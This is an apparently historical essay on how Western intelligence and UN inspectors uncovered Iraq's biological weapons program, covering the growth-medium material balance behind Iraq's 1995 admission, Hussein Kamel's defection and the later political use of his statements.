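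The failure to identify Al Hakam is harder to explain, since it had the usual signs: it was heavily guarded, stood alone in the desert and was laid out like Al Muthanna. Nobody connected these signs with biological weapons. No report pointed to the site, so it presumably looked like one more guarded compound in a heavily armed country.

Air handling also misled analysts because they expected a weapons plant to have filters and sealed rooms to protect its workers, as a Western one would. UNSCOM's inspectors were later astonished to find that Iraq had produced agents and filled weapons in buildings without these protections. American analysts had made a similar mistake about Vozrozhdeniye Island when they expected a Soviet test range to look like an American one.

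The most wasteful error concerned refrigerated bunkers. Two bunkers at Salman Pak had cooling units, so analysts suspected that similar bunkers at ammunition depots across Iraq held biological weapons. The coalition destroyed or badly damaged 19 of them and found two more too late to attack. The DIA (1996) could not confirm that any had held biological material, and the CIA now believes that none did when they were bombed.

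There were reasons from the start to doubt that the bunkers held biological weapons. One Salman Pak bunker had been refrigerated since at least July 1983, when Iraq was only restarting its program and had nothing to store. Together the bunkers could hold far more than a biological arsenal required. Defense Department analysts had noted that they could hold chemical weapons, fuel-air explosives or guided weapons. But a commander who feared an anthrax attack had good reason to bomb the bunkers even if they were unlikely to contain biological weapons.

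### The infant formula plant

The coalition's attack on the infant formula plant at Abu Ghraib became a public embarrassment. Peter Arnett of CNN reported from the wreckage, where visitors saw bags of Nestlé infant formula. American officials said the site was a biological weapons plant. Before the war, analysts had seen an air-filtration system on its largest building and guards who seemed to them out of place at a milk factory. They also had unconfirmed reports of industrial fermenters and special filters inside. The air-filtration system was weak evidence, since an infant formula factory also needs clean air.

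UNMOVIC describes the plant as part of a civilian industrial program, built by foreign contractors from 1977 onward. UNSCOM never confirmed that the plant had held biological agents. But Smithson reports that engineers from Salman Pak and from Iraq's nuclear center spent several months there in 1989 trying to get it working. Inspectors later found a large sterilizer outside with no obvious use in making formula. Some suspected that Iraq had meant the plant to support weapons production elsewhere, and Iraq never explained its role.

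The Nestlé bags did not settle what the plant made either, because the company said it had never made formula in Iraq. The American claim that the plant was making biological weapons still lacks good evidence, although people from the weapons program had taken an interest in the plant.

### What the suppliers knew

While intelligence analysts studied overhead images of Iraqi buildings, foreign suppliers had records of what Iraq was buying. Iraqi institutions ordered cultures of dangerous microbes from the American Type Culture Collection and the Pasteur Institute in France, which supplied them to researchers. In 1988 the British company Oxoid sold Iraq's health ministry about 40 tons of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow microbes. Hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections. The shipment went to the weapons scientists, and UN inspectors later used such purchases to challenge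 Iraq's denials. Other European firms sold Iraq laboratory and production equipment.

Iraq hid little of this from the sellers except its purpose. Two people connected with the weapons program even attended an anthrax conference in Britain in August 1988, hoping to meet scientists from the British biological defense institute.

The US government had some of the records itself. *The Riegle Report* (1994) came out of a Senate Banking Committee inquiry, begun in October 1992, into American exports to Iraq before the war. It describes a supplier's records from 1985 onward, which showed that the supplier had sent disease-causing microbes to Iraq under Commerce Department licenses. The Commerce Department was therefore approving these exports while intelligence analysts were trying to establish what Iraq was working on.

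No office was responsible for piecing together Iraq's purchases. Records were scattered among private companies and institutes in several countries, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had no inspectorate that could ask for them. Each order also looked reasonable by itself, because universities study microbes and health ministries buy growth medium. A clerk who saw one sale had no reason to compare it with sales by other firms.

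Intelligence agencies had some of the evidence. By 1990 American analysts had linked Taji to a front organization for Iraq's biological program, and they knew that Iraq had recently bought spraying equipment. In February 1991 the *New Republic* published an article on how the United States had helped Iraq obtain germ weapons. Iraqi officials expected UNSCOM to find the orders placed with the American collection, so they handed over a set of cultures during the first biological inspection and adjusted their story accordingly.

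Trade records could also mislead. A foreign company took orders for fermenters for Latifiyah but never delivered them, which may help explain why the site was on the target list. *Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)*, a set of American intelligence answers, shows that analysts suspected a biological facility at Latifiyah before they knew its location.

Even a complete record of sales to Iraq might not have led anyone to Al Hakam. It would have shown that Iraq had bought far more growth medium than its hospitals needed, which was strong evidence of large-scale production somewhere. But the health ministry was the buyer on paper, and Iraq had failed to buy the large equipment it wanted for Al Hakam from foreign suppliers, so it took equipment from Al Kindi and Al Taji instead. An analyst who traced the original equipment orders would have arrived at those two sites, both of which the coalition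 bombed.

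## How UN inspectors forced Iraq's admission of July 1995

Intelligence agencies had missed Al Hakam, but the cease-fire obliged Iraq to declare its biological equipment, and in 1991 Iraq told UNSCOM about the plant's fermenters. It described the plant as a civilian factory. UNSCOM did not disprove this until 1995, and its best evidence was a calculation about the growth medium that Iraq had bought in bulk from European firms.

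### The inspectors' powers

In Resolution 687 of April 1991, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare the locations, types and amounts of its chemical and biological weapons, along with the plants and laboratories used to develop and make them. Iraq then had to let UNSCOM destroy them or make them harmless. The Council also made Iraq ratify the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which it had signed in 1972, and Iraq did so in June 1991. The ban on Iraqi exports, above all oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. Iraq badly wanted the ban lifted, and UNSCOM reported to the Council on most of these obligations, so its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, had influence over Iraq.

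The resolution did not spell out what inspectors could do in Iraq. Jonathan Tucker, who later served as an UNSCOM inspector, writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) that UN officials drafted a list of rights, which Iraq first rejected as an infringement of its sovereignty. Iraq gave in on May 14, 1991, under heavy pressure that included an implicit threat of renewed war. Inspectors could now visit any site, declared or not, without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could also copy documents, interview staff, take samples, install cameras and fly over the country.

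From September 1991 the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. UNSCOM chose what to photograph and kept the film. This made its analysts less dependent on American satellite images. Those images were so secret that only the chairman's office and the chief inspectors could see them, and nobody at UNSCOM could keep copies. By the end of May 1995 the U-2 had flown 250 missions and UNSCOM's helicopter team had flown 580, according to the United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995).

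### Three slow years

David Kelly, a British specialist, led the first biological inspection in August 1991. Two weeks before his team reached Salman Pak, Iraqi workers tore down laboratory buildings that had survived the bombing, crushed a steel test chamber and spread fresh soil over the site. Iraq admitted only to a small military research program there. By its account, ten people had worked on three kinds of bacteria from 1986 to 1990 and had written ten papers. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq had named top officials and technical staff but hardly anyone in between, and suspected it was hiding its senior scientists. UNSCOM eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked in the program.

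UNSCOM did not pursue the matter for some time. "The whole of 1992 the biological issue was on the back burner," Ekeus told Smithson (*Annotation to Germ Gambits*, 2011). His staff had a huge stock of chemical weapons to destroy, and governments worried more about Iraq's nuclear work and its missiles. American intelligence offered little help. Ekeus's deputy recalled that in nine months only one American briefer raised biology, and he "mumbled" that Iraq probably had a larger program but gave no usable lead. In June 1992 Karen Jansen, who ran UNSCOM's biological desk, told a newspaper that the inspectors would never really know more than Iraq had declared.

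The inspectors also shared the prewar analysts' assumption about safety equipment. Ekeus had told his teams that finding it would lead them to the program. Johan Santesson, one of his most trusted experts, answered that the Iraqis "don't know how to spell 'safety'". In April 1994 an inspection team still recommended tagging and monitoring dual-use equipment only if it belonged to a high-containment laboratory, and its leader thought it senseless to make Iraq declare brewery fermenters. Under that rule UNSCOM would probably not have tagged or monitored the fermenters at Al Hakam.

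UNSCOM changed its approach because a few people insisted. Ekeus said that Annick Paul-Henriot, who believed Iraq had a weapons program, "gave me no peace". Richard Spertzel, a veteran of American biological defense work, joined the staff in the spring of 1994 and spent his first weeks reviewing the files. That autumn, two staff members told Ekeus they would resign unless he authorized more frequent and thorough inspections, and he agreed.

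### A feed factory in the desert

Iraq said that Al Hakam had always been a plant for making single-cell protein, a microbial product used in animal feed, and that it now also made a bacterial pesticide. UNSCOM explained its doubts in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), which it submitted that April. Iraq claimed to have planned one of the largest plants of its kind in the world, but could not produce any public announcement of it. No foreign contractor or supplier had visited. Iraq had also told the seller of one fermenter that the machine was going to a different site. The widely spaced buildings and strict security would have suited a military plant, or one that handled dangerous microbes, better than a commercial feed factory.

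The equipment did not suit a feed factory either. Spertzel told the Christian Science Monitor that most producers of this protein scoffed at fermenters holding less than 100,000 liters, and Al Hakam's were far smaller. The building that Iraq called an animal house was designed with costly filters for both incoming and outgoing air. Iraq said they prevented the spread of animal diseases. That might explain filtering the incoming air, but a chicken shed hardly needs to filter the air that leaves it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*, inspectors recalled seeing three scrawny chickens. Another inspector found cages big enough for primates at the back of the animal house.

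The pesticide line was odd too. Its drier produced a powder so fine that it would drift away instead of settling on crops, and the product could not kill insects.

All this made the cover story hard to believe, but it did not prove that Iraq had made weapons. A badly run state enterprise might also be secretive, overguarded and bad at making pesticide. American scientists tested a sample from the drier and at first identified it as a harmless strain of anthrax, which some inspectors took as confirmation that Iraq was practicing for the dangerous kind. Further tests showed that it was the closely related pesticide bacterium, as Iraq had said.

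Inspectors still disagreed about Al Hakam in February 1995. French and Russian inspectors did not believe that a weapons plant could operate without elaborate ventilation, which Al Hakam lacked. One team that month reported no evident ability to produce biological agents there. Tucker, who also visited that month, believed that Iraq had left out the ventilation to hide the plant's purpose.

The ventilation that the skeptics were looking for at Al Hakam was probably missing at least as much because of a failed purchase as because of deception. In October 1994 the CIA told UNSCOM that Iraq had tried to buy ventilation equipment for Project 324, but the agency did not know what the project was or where it was located. Inspectors asked Iraqi engineers about this and other code names until they could connect the order to Al Hakam.

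### The missing growth medium

A material balance compares what someone acquired with what they used, destroyed or still hold, to show what is missing. UNSCOM tried to draw one up for Iraq's growth medium, which is needed to grow bacteria. Iraq had bought its supply abroad, so the sellers had records that Iraqi officials could not alter.

In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing office, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, imported nearly 39 metric tons of growth medium, officially on behalf of the health ministry. UNSCOM found about 22 tons of it still in Iraq, leaving about 17 tons unaccounted for. Later accounts often say that Iraq imported 42 tons and that 20 were missing. The 42 tons is a total for all imports before 1991. UNSCOM learned that Iraq had bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, which probably explains the difference.

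Iraq said that the medium was for hospital laboratories. UNSCOM could test this claim against Iraq's own declarations, in which it reported that all its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year in total between 1987 and 1994. The table uses the full 200 kilograms, which favors Iraq.

| | Purchases by one office in 1988 | All known imports before 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 39 tons | 42 tons |
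| Found by inspectors | 22 tons | 22 tons |
| Missing | 17 tons | 20 tons |
| Years the imports would last the hospitals | 195 | 210 |
| Years the missing part would last them | 85 | 100 |

The manufacturers guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. In five years the hospitals would have used one ton at most, so the office had bought at least 39 times what they could use before the guarantee ran out. Iraq's declarations on hospital use were vague and kept changing, but an error in them could hardly explain the missing 17 tons. Even if the hospitals had needed ten times as much as Iraq stated, they would have used at most ten tons in five years.

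Iraq said that it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of them after the Gulf War, along with the records of their delivery and use. This account could explain the missing 17 tons even if the hospitals had only stored the medium. But none of it had gone to Baghdad or any other region without riots, where inspectors might have looked for it. Iraq also had not replaced the hospitals' losses, although it still had tons of the same medium in good condition.

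The kind of medium and the size of the packages helped to refute this version by showing that the shipment had not been bought for hospitals. Laboratories use many types of medium for different tests, but the 1988 shipment contained large amounts of only a few, and not the ones hospitals use most. The types Iraq bought would support the growth of the bacteria it admitted having studied at Salman Pak.

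Opened medium also spoils quickly because the powder absorbs water from the air. Suppliers therefore normally sell it to hospitals in packages of 100 grams to one kilogram, but Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. At the declared rate of use, a 100-kilogram drum would have supplied all the country's hospitals for at least six months, so a laboratory that opened one would have had to throw nearly all of it away.

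Iraqi officials called the order a one-time mistake. General Amer Rasheed, who ran the country's military industries, said it began as one ton, to supply all the hospitals for a year. By his account, colleagues raised it to five tons to cover five years, then increased it again to be safe, and senior officials finally made it forty. Even the original one ton was at least five times what Iraq said its hospitals used in a year. The health ministry had meanwhile kept buying medium in small packages through its own import office. It ordered a few kilograms of two types only months after the other office had bought more than two tons of the same types.

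Iraq then produced store receipts, inventories and sales lists from 1989 that recorded the delivery of 20 tons to hospitals in seven provinces. The figures matched perfectly, but forensic examiners found that the paper had not been available on the dates written on it. The same ink appeared on every sheet, and documents dated months apart had consecutive serial numbers. Iraq admitted that it had "recreated" the documents and said that the originals were lost.

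The balance could not show where the medium had gone. Vaccine makers and other industrial users also buy it in bulk, and a country with several such plants might have had an innocent use for 17 tons. But Iraq had said the medium was for hospitals, and once that explanation failed, it had no other to offer. UNSCOM also had evidence of other purchases that made an innocent use unlikely. For example, a supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order strains of anthrax known to be suited to weapons, though Iraq flatly denied it.

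### Where the figures came from

The first lead on the medium came from Israeli officials, who told two members of UNSCOM's staff in late May or early June 1994 that Iraq had imported a large quantity. In January 1995, at meetings in two Manhattan apartments, the Israelis put the amount at 39 tons and handed over some documents.

UNSCOM could have noticed some of this without them. In the summer of 1994, inspectors saw barrels from Oxoid in a warehouse at Al Hakam, with labels that read "URGENT Medical Supplies". UNSCOM also had video on file of medium in a store at Al Adile. "Why didn't we see that before?" Terence Taylor, one of its chief inspectors, later asked. He blamed the way UNSCOM had divided up its information. Someone who knew of only one drum of medium could not tell that it was significant.

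Ekeus then wrote to the ambassadors of Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland, naming companies in each country so that the governments would find it hard to ignore him. He had sent a more general appeal to many countries in 1992, but it brought in little about biology because most governments assumed that exports of growth medium and fermenters were harmless. His new letters produced much more information. In early April 1995 Rod Barton, an Australian inspector, read Oxoid's sales file on Iraq. He and Spertzel also went to Fluka, a Swiss company, which opened its records of sales in 1988 and 1989. But a German manufacturer refused to cooperate even when the inspectors showed it a telex recording Iraq's order.

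The inspectors also worked out how the Iraqi purchasing office numbered its orders. If they held a document from the 96th purchase of 1989, they knew the office had made at least 95 others for the program that year and could ask about them.

The other half of the balance depended on counting drums in Iraq. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a German veterinarian who led inspection teams, did this in March 1995. She photographed every container and recorded its maker, serial number, labels, weight and actual contents, then sealed the storeroom. In one place she could tell that someone had refilled barrels, because the bags inside were blue and the supplier's were clear.

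Iraqi officials had told her that the drums at Al Adile had stood there untouched since arriving in the country. But she noticed mouse droppings on the lids, even on drums in the middle of the stacks, which must therefore once have been on top. In 1998 Iraq finally said that the medium had gone first to Salman Pak, where the shed's low ceiling kept workers from stacking the drums very high.

UNSCOM learned what to look for from Israel's tip, but its case did not depend on trusting Israel. The sellers' files and the count in Iraq came from people with no shared interest in the result, and Iraq itself had supplied the figure for hospital use.

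### From confrontation to admission

While this work went on, UNSCOM's inspectors interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. Barton had been unsure whether Iraq had a full weapons program. He became convinced it did when Rihab Taha, the scientist who had led the biological work, broke down under Kelly's questions. Her distress was weak evidence, since an innocent official might also have feared giving a wrong answer in front of government minders.

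In February 1995 UNSCOM told Iraq that it believed Al Hakam was a weapons plant. Iraq denied this. In March it submitted a new declaration, officially "full, final and complete", which repeated the story of ten researchers. UNSCOM saw no point in checking the declaration. Ekeus wanted to be sure of his case before taking it to the Security Council, so on April 6 and 7 he had experts from eight countries examine the evidence.

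His report of April 10 concluded only that there was "a high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials for biological weapons and used part of them to produce agents. A later UNSCOM summary is bolder. According to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, which draws on UNSCOM's reports, the inspectors had already reached the "unequivocal conclusion" that Iraq had produced biological weapons, and confronted Iraq with this in February 1995. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes the same passage. But UNSCOM wrote it in October 1996, long after Iraq had confessed, and hindsight may have influenced the wording. Tucker, who was at Al Hakam that February, remembered that the inspectors were still unsure.

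The report mattered because France and Russia were pressing the Council to lift the sanctions. Tucker credits UNSCOM's detective work with persuading the Council to keep them. Iraq first tried publicity, showing foreign reporters around Al Hakam in April, where Taha pointed out a blackboard with the daily count of eggs. In May the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Ekeus that Iraq would settle the biological question in late June if UNSCOM reported that the chemical and missile questions were closed and that its monitoring system was working. Until then, Iraqi officials refused even to meet Ekeus's biologists.

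Ekeus reported in June that most of the work on missiles and chemical weapons was complete, but that Iraq had still not accounted for its biological program. This gave Aziz part of what he had asked for, and on June 30 he told Ekeus that he found enough in the report to go ahead. The next day, July 1, 1995, Iraqi officials admitted in a short oral statement to an offensive biological weapons program that had run from April 1986 to September 1990 and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. They firmly denied putting either agent into weapons.

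UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to the commission's investigations and to "irrefutable evidence". Without that evidence, the Security Council might well have lifted the sanctions, and Iraq would have had no reason to admit anything. But Iraq timed the admission according to what it hoped to gain. The Soviet Union, which faced no comparable penalty, kept denying its program even after foreign visitors had seen the fermenters.

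The admission confirmed that the program existed but revealed little reliable information about what Iraq had done. Iraq put its new account in writing later in July. UNSCOM reported in the United Nations' next *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), dated October 11, that the inspectors strongly suspected Iraq had adjusted its production figures to account for the missing medium. Iraq knew how much it had to explain because UNSCOM had published the amount in April. Tucker saw the same pattern in all of Iraq's weapons declarations, which increasingly resembled what Western intelligence already believed. A close match between Iraq's figures and UNSCOM's balance therefore did not show that either was right. Iraq continued to deny that it had made finished weapons until August, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons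 programs, fled to Jordan.

### Photographs and visits

UNSCOM used aerial photographs throughout, though more to guide inspectors than to settle questions. Analysts drew site maps from them before surprise visits and searched them for places Iraq had not declared. Inspectors on the ground then found out what the pictures showed, and sometimes that the analysts had been wrong. In July 1991, for example, the United States told UNSCOM that satellite images showed undeclared Scud missiles at an Iraqi base, but a team that arrived within 48 hours found decoys.

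American intelligence also helped the inspectors. In June 1991 nuclear inspectors glimpsed trucks carrying huge magnets used to enrich uranium, but guards kept them out of the barracks where the trucks were parked, and the trucks had gone by the time the inspectors got in. American satellites found the trucks at another base, and the inspectors arrived as the trucks were driving out. American analysts had earlier seen these same saucer-shaped magnets in pictures but could not identify them until a human source explained what they were.

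Photographs from the spring of 1991 showed Iraqis digging trenches at Salman Pak, then leveling the ground and farming it. Inspectors thought that Iraq might have buried equipment, containers of agent or the remains of test victims there. When they came to dig in the summer of 1994, Iraqi officials brought clergymen who pleaded with them not to disturb a cemetery. The team dug anyway and found nothing incriminating. The photographs had shown where and when Iraq dug the trenches, but neither they nor the excavation showed why.

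Inspectors also missed things at close range. Hamish Killip, a British member of UNSCOM, recalled walking past some black tanks without realizing that they were stainless steel, and therefore valuable equipment worth asking about.

### Living with the inspectors, 1995 to 1998

UNSCOM also had to make sure that Iraq did not restart its weapons program. Full biological monitoring began on April 4, 1995, with a team based in Baghdad, and by October it covered 79 sites. Only five had played a known and significant part in the weapons program. The others included 35 research institutes and university departments, 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, eight diagnostic laboratories and five makers of vaccines or medicines. Inspectors tagged equipment, watched three sites by camera and usually came without warning. They made more than 150 visits in the first six months, over 20 of them to Al Hakam,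 which UNSCOM demolished in 1996. By 1998 a group of 11 inspectors was responsible for 91 sites and 1,335 tagged items, and it was still finding equipment that Iraq should have declared.

Kraatz-Wadsack, who helped set up this system and ran it, argues for resident inspectors in a 2022 paper summarized in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. She says inspections inside a country can give faster and more accurate information than any other source, and that unannounced visits by experts are the strongest tool. A team living in the country can make such visits at any time and gets to know each site well enough to notice changes. She believes the system deterred Iraq from resuming prohibited biological work, and nobody has since found evidence that Iraq did any while the monitors were there.

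Her own count of the drums is a good argument for patient work on site, which a visiting delegation could not have done in an afternoon. The claim about deterrence is harder to test. Iraq was also under sanctions, had lost its main plant and expected any discovery to prolong the embargo, so the monitors were not the only reason for its restraint. Their presence must still have made reviving the program harder and riskier.

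UNSCOM never closed the material balance. The large gap in it was enough to disprove Iraq's innocent explanation, but showing that a country has nothing left requires knowing both how much it made and how much it destroyed. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons and the records itself, with no inspectors present. In January 1999 UNSCOM told the United Nations Security Council that it could not present a biological balance because it had "no firm basis for either side".

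The method also depends on imports, because a state that makes its own medium leaves no sales records abroad. By December 1994 staff at Al Hakam were trying to produce their own medium so that they would not need foreign suppliers.

The most common objection is that hardly any government would accept such inspections. Iraq had lost a war, could not sell its oil freely and faced the threat of further attack, yet it held out for four years. Two former chief inspectors, David Huxsoll and Åke Sellström, told Smithson that an ordinary treaty was very unlikely to allow so many surprise inspections or to back them with military force. UNMOVIC also thought UNSCOM's powers were unlikely to be a blueprint for future inspections. Tucker agreed that no negotiated treaty could be as intrusive, but expected inspectors elsewhere to face the same evasions on a smaller scale and so need some of the same methods.

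The objection is weaker for the first half of the balance. UNSCOM needed Iraq's submission to count the drums at Al Adile, but it learned how many Iraq had bought from files in Britain and Switzerland. Either government could have asked its exporters for the same figures at the time.

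## Hussein Kamel's defection and the later checks on Iraq's account

On August 4, 1995, a month after admitting that it had produced biological agents, Iraq gave UNSCOM another "full, final and complete" declaration, in which it still denied putting any agent into weapons. Hussein Kamel then fled to Jordan. On August 17, Iraq withdrew the declaration and said that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

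Kamel was married to Saddam Hussein's eldest daughter and had overseen Iraq's military industries since 1987. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, judged that by 1990 he was "very likely, the second most powerful man in Iraq". He had no technical training, but he controlled the budgets and the people. The group thought he may have left mainly because of a feud with Saddam's son Uday. In Time's *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, an interview published that September, Kamel said he had acted in "the interests of the country". He also denied meeting CIA officials, but the magazine's sources contradicted him.

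### Two weeks in August

Iraq was threatening to end its cooperation with the inspectors when Kamel left. Saddam had hinted at this in a speech on July 17, and his foreign minister then set a deadline of August 31 for progress toward lifting sanctions. Tariq Aziz repeated the threat to Rolf Ekeus in Baghdad on August 5, according to UNSCOM's report in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of October 11. Kamel left Baghdad on August 7 and reached Amman the next day. Ekeus still passed the ultimatum on to the Security Council on August 10.

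Iraq changed course within days. On August 13 General Amer Rasheed wrote to Ekeus, inviting him back. The letter said that Kamel had hidden important information by ordering technical staff not to disclose it, or even to tell Rasheed and Aziz about the order. Aziz dropped the deadline the following day.

Ekeus arrived on August 17, and that evening Iraqi officials gave him a very different history of the biological program. They now said the program had begun in the mid-1970s instead of 1986 and had included more agents and sites. They also said the armed forces had sent the filled bombs and warheads to four locations in January 1991. Iraq later lowered its count of the bombs to 157.

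On August 20, as Ekeus was about to leave, he complained publicly that Iraq had not handed over a single document to support all this. Rasheed then asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that Rasheed said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus's team found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some banned hardware. The boxes held well over half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear program.

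Iraq had said for years that it had destroyed all such records. After the discovery, officials admitted that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack their important documents and give them to the security services. UNSCOM doubted that it had received everything. The boxes contained nothing from the military industries' headquarters or the defense ministry's archives, and only a small part of the paperwork that the biological program must have produced.

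The story that Kamel had deceived his own government was convenient for that government but mostly false. In August 1998 Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, reminded Aziz that Aziz himself had said Iraq denied the biological program on his personal instructions (*Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*). Kamel also took part in the concealment. The Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare* (2004) reports that he decided in 1991 to leave Al Hakam out of Iraq's declarations on biological weapons, and that Saddam approved.

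### What Kamel said in Amman

UN officials first questioned Kamel on the evening of August 22, five days after Iraq admitted filling weapons. Ekeus, Maurizio Zifferero of the International Atomic Energy Agency and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM met him for about three hours, with an interpreter from the Jordanian court. Smidovich's record of the meeting, UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, is 15 pages long, and about two of those pages cover biological weapons.

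The visitors supplied most of the facts on that subject. Ekeus showed Kamel a diagram of the program and told him that UNSCOM knew about the bombs filled in December 1990. Kamel agreed. When Ekeus asked about missile warheads, Kamel said there had been "very few". Ekeus suggested 25, and Kamel said yes. He could not remember medical terms and gave no figures for the amounts of agent.

Kamel did add that Al Daura, the converted vaccine plant, had made anthrax. Iraq had just declared that the plant made botulinum toxin. UN inspectors later found traces of anthrax on equipment there, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the plant had made anthrax, although senior Iraqi officials continued to deny it.

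He was less accurate about other weapons, whether from poor memory or a lack of candor. He said that work on the nerve agent VX had ended with the Iran-Iraq war in 1988, but the new evidence showed it had continued until December 1990. He also said there had been no flight tests of chemical warheads, then conceded there might have been one, but Iraq admitted to three the following month.

Most importantly, Kamel answered "nothing remained" when asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents. He later said that he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons, and that biological weapons, missiles and everything nuclear were gone too. Iraq had kept blueprints, missile molds, computer disks and two missile launchers, which he thought it would use to resume production.

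Hussein Kamel gave inconsistent accounts of when the destruction took place. He first said it followed the inspectors' visits. When Smidovich objected that the inspectors had found no traces of it, Kamel said it had happened before they came, and then that it had happened in the month they arrived. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* summarizes only the first version.

Kamel also said the idea that the documents had been hidden on his farm was a joke. According to some later accounts, he left Iraq with crates of secret papers, but the UN's account is clear that Iraqi officials led Ekeus to the documents.

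### Who deserves the credit

More than five weeks before Kamel left, UNSCOM's work on the missing growth medium had led Iraq to admit producing biological agents. The common claim that a defector uncovered Iraq's biological weapons program gets this order wrong.

UNSCOM had also suspected that weapons existed. In July its experts told Iraq that the question was still open. When they read a draft of the new declaration later that month, they noticed that its gaps seemed designed to hide the filling of weapons and the military's part in the program. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of December 17, another UNSCOM report, said that the August disclosures confirmed what the commission had believed "for a considerable time".

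But UNSCOM went too far in October 1995 when it said that it had "detected and identified" a program that included filled and deployed weapons, because it had only suspected the bombs and warheads until Iraq disclosed them. Iraq formally denied making such weapons on August 4, then disclosed them voluntarily on August 17. Kamel's defection is the only known event between those dates that explains the change. The Iraq Survey Group found that the defection caught Iraq's leaders off guard, Saddam above all, and that they had to work out quickly what Kamel might reveal.

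The defection may also have saved the inspections. UNSCOM thought that "a most serious crisis" would have followed if Iraq had kept to its deadline of August 31. In an April 1996 article, *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, Terence Taylor wrote that more than four years of the most intrusive inspections any country had faced had revealed "little of substance" about the program's scale and nature. He saw this as discouraging for anyone who hoped to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

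UNSCOM came to treat the defection as a turning point. The Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors, Türk and van Walsum (1999), circulated a report by the commission in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*. In it, UNSCOM divided its work into the periods before and after August 1995. The commission said that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it during the first period, and that it had been forced to revise favorable conclusions it had generally based on Iraq's word.

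This division fits missiles and chemical weapons better than biological weapons. Two months after Ekeus reported that most of the work in those two fields was complete, UNSCOM learned that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale. Iraq had also claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles, rather than the actual 83, to hide that it was building its own engines. UNSCOM had never reached a comparable conclusion about biological weapons, because it had already decided that Iraq was lying about them.

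The inspectors therefore confirmed the program, and the defection led to much of what outsiders learned about its weapons, agents and sites. The defection's effect also depended on the inspectors, because Iraq expected Kamel to talk to people who knew enough to question him and could go to the places he named. If UNSCOM had already left, Iraq could have dismissed him as a disgruntled relative.

Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, supposedly after being promised a pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

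### How officials cited him in 2002 and 2003

Kamel's defection became part of the case for invading Iraq. FAIR, an American press-monitoring group, collected the main examples in 2003. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that "we often learned more as the result of defections" than from inspections. On October 7, President George W. Bush said that Kamel's defection had forced Iraq to admit making more than 30,000 liters of anthrax and other agents, and he described "a massive stockpile" that nobody had accounted for. Secretary of State Colin Powell cited Kamel when he discussed VX in his speech to the Security Council on February 5, 2003.

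Bush's figure came from Iraq. After the defection, Iraq declared amounts of the four main agents that add up to just over 30,000 liters. Neither Bush nor Powell mentioned that Kamel had told the UN that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

*Newsweek* reported Kamel's statement in late February 2003. It added that he had told American and British intelligence the same thing, and that the inspectors had kept quiet about it, hoping to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. A CIA spokesman called the story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Two days later Glen Rangwala of Cambridge University posted the UN's record of the interview online. Few American news organizations covered the story.

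Ekeus now called Kamel "a consummate liar". He said it was absurd to claim that Iraq had destroyed everything in 1991, since UN inspectors had destroyed large quantities of chemical weapons between 1992 and 1994. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, replied that Ekeus was confusing the weapons Iraq had declared, which the UN destroyed, with the hidden weapons Kamel was talking about. Ritter's explanation is the better one, and Ekeus's objection hardly applies to biological weapons. Before August 1995 Iraq had not admitted to having any, so the inspectors had none to destroy.

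Officials in 2003 still had reasons to doubt Kamel. His dates conflicted, and he had been wrong about VX. Iraq claimed to have destroyed 15 biological warheads all at once in July 1991, but UNSCOM had examined the remains and concluded that Iraq must have kept some for longer. But nobody could weigh these doubts without knowing what Kamel had said. Politicians who cited him to show how much Iraq had made should have added that he also said the weapons no longer existed.

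Cheney's preference for defectors had another weakness. The 2002 claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested on a single defector, a chemical engineer whose story proved false. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) judged the engineer's reliability "highly questionable".

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, investigators could question Iraqi leaders and scientists who no longer had a government to protect. Many were prisoners with reasons to minimize their own part, but the Iraq Survey Group could check their accounts against one another, captured papers and what was left at the sites.

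The Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report largely supported Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. It judged that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had probably destroyed its bulk agent. Saddam had ordered Kamel to get rid of undeclared weapons in July 1991, after inspections proved more thorough than the leadership had expected. Iraq kept poor records of the destruction, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone.

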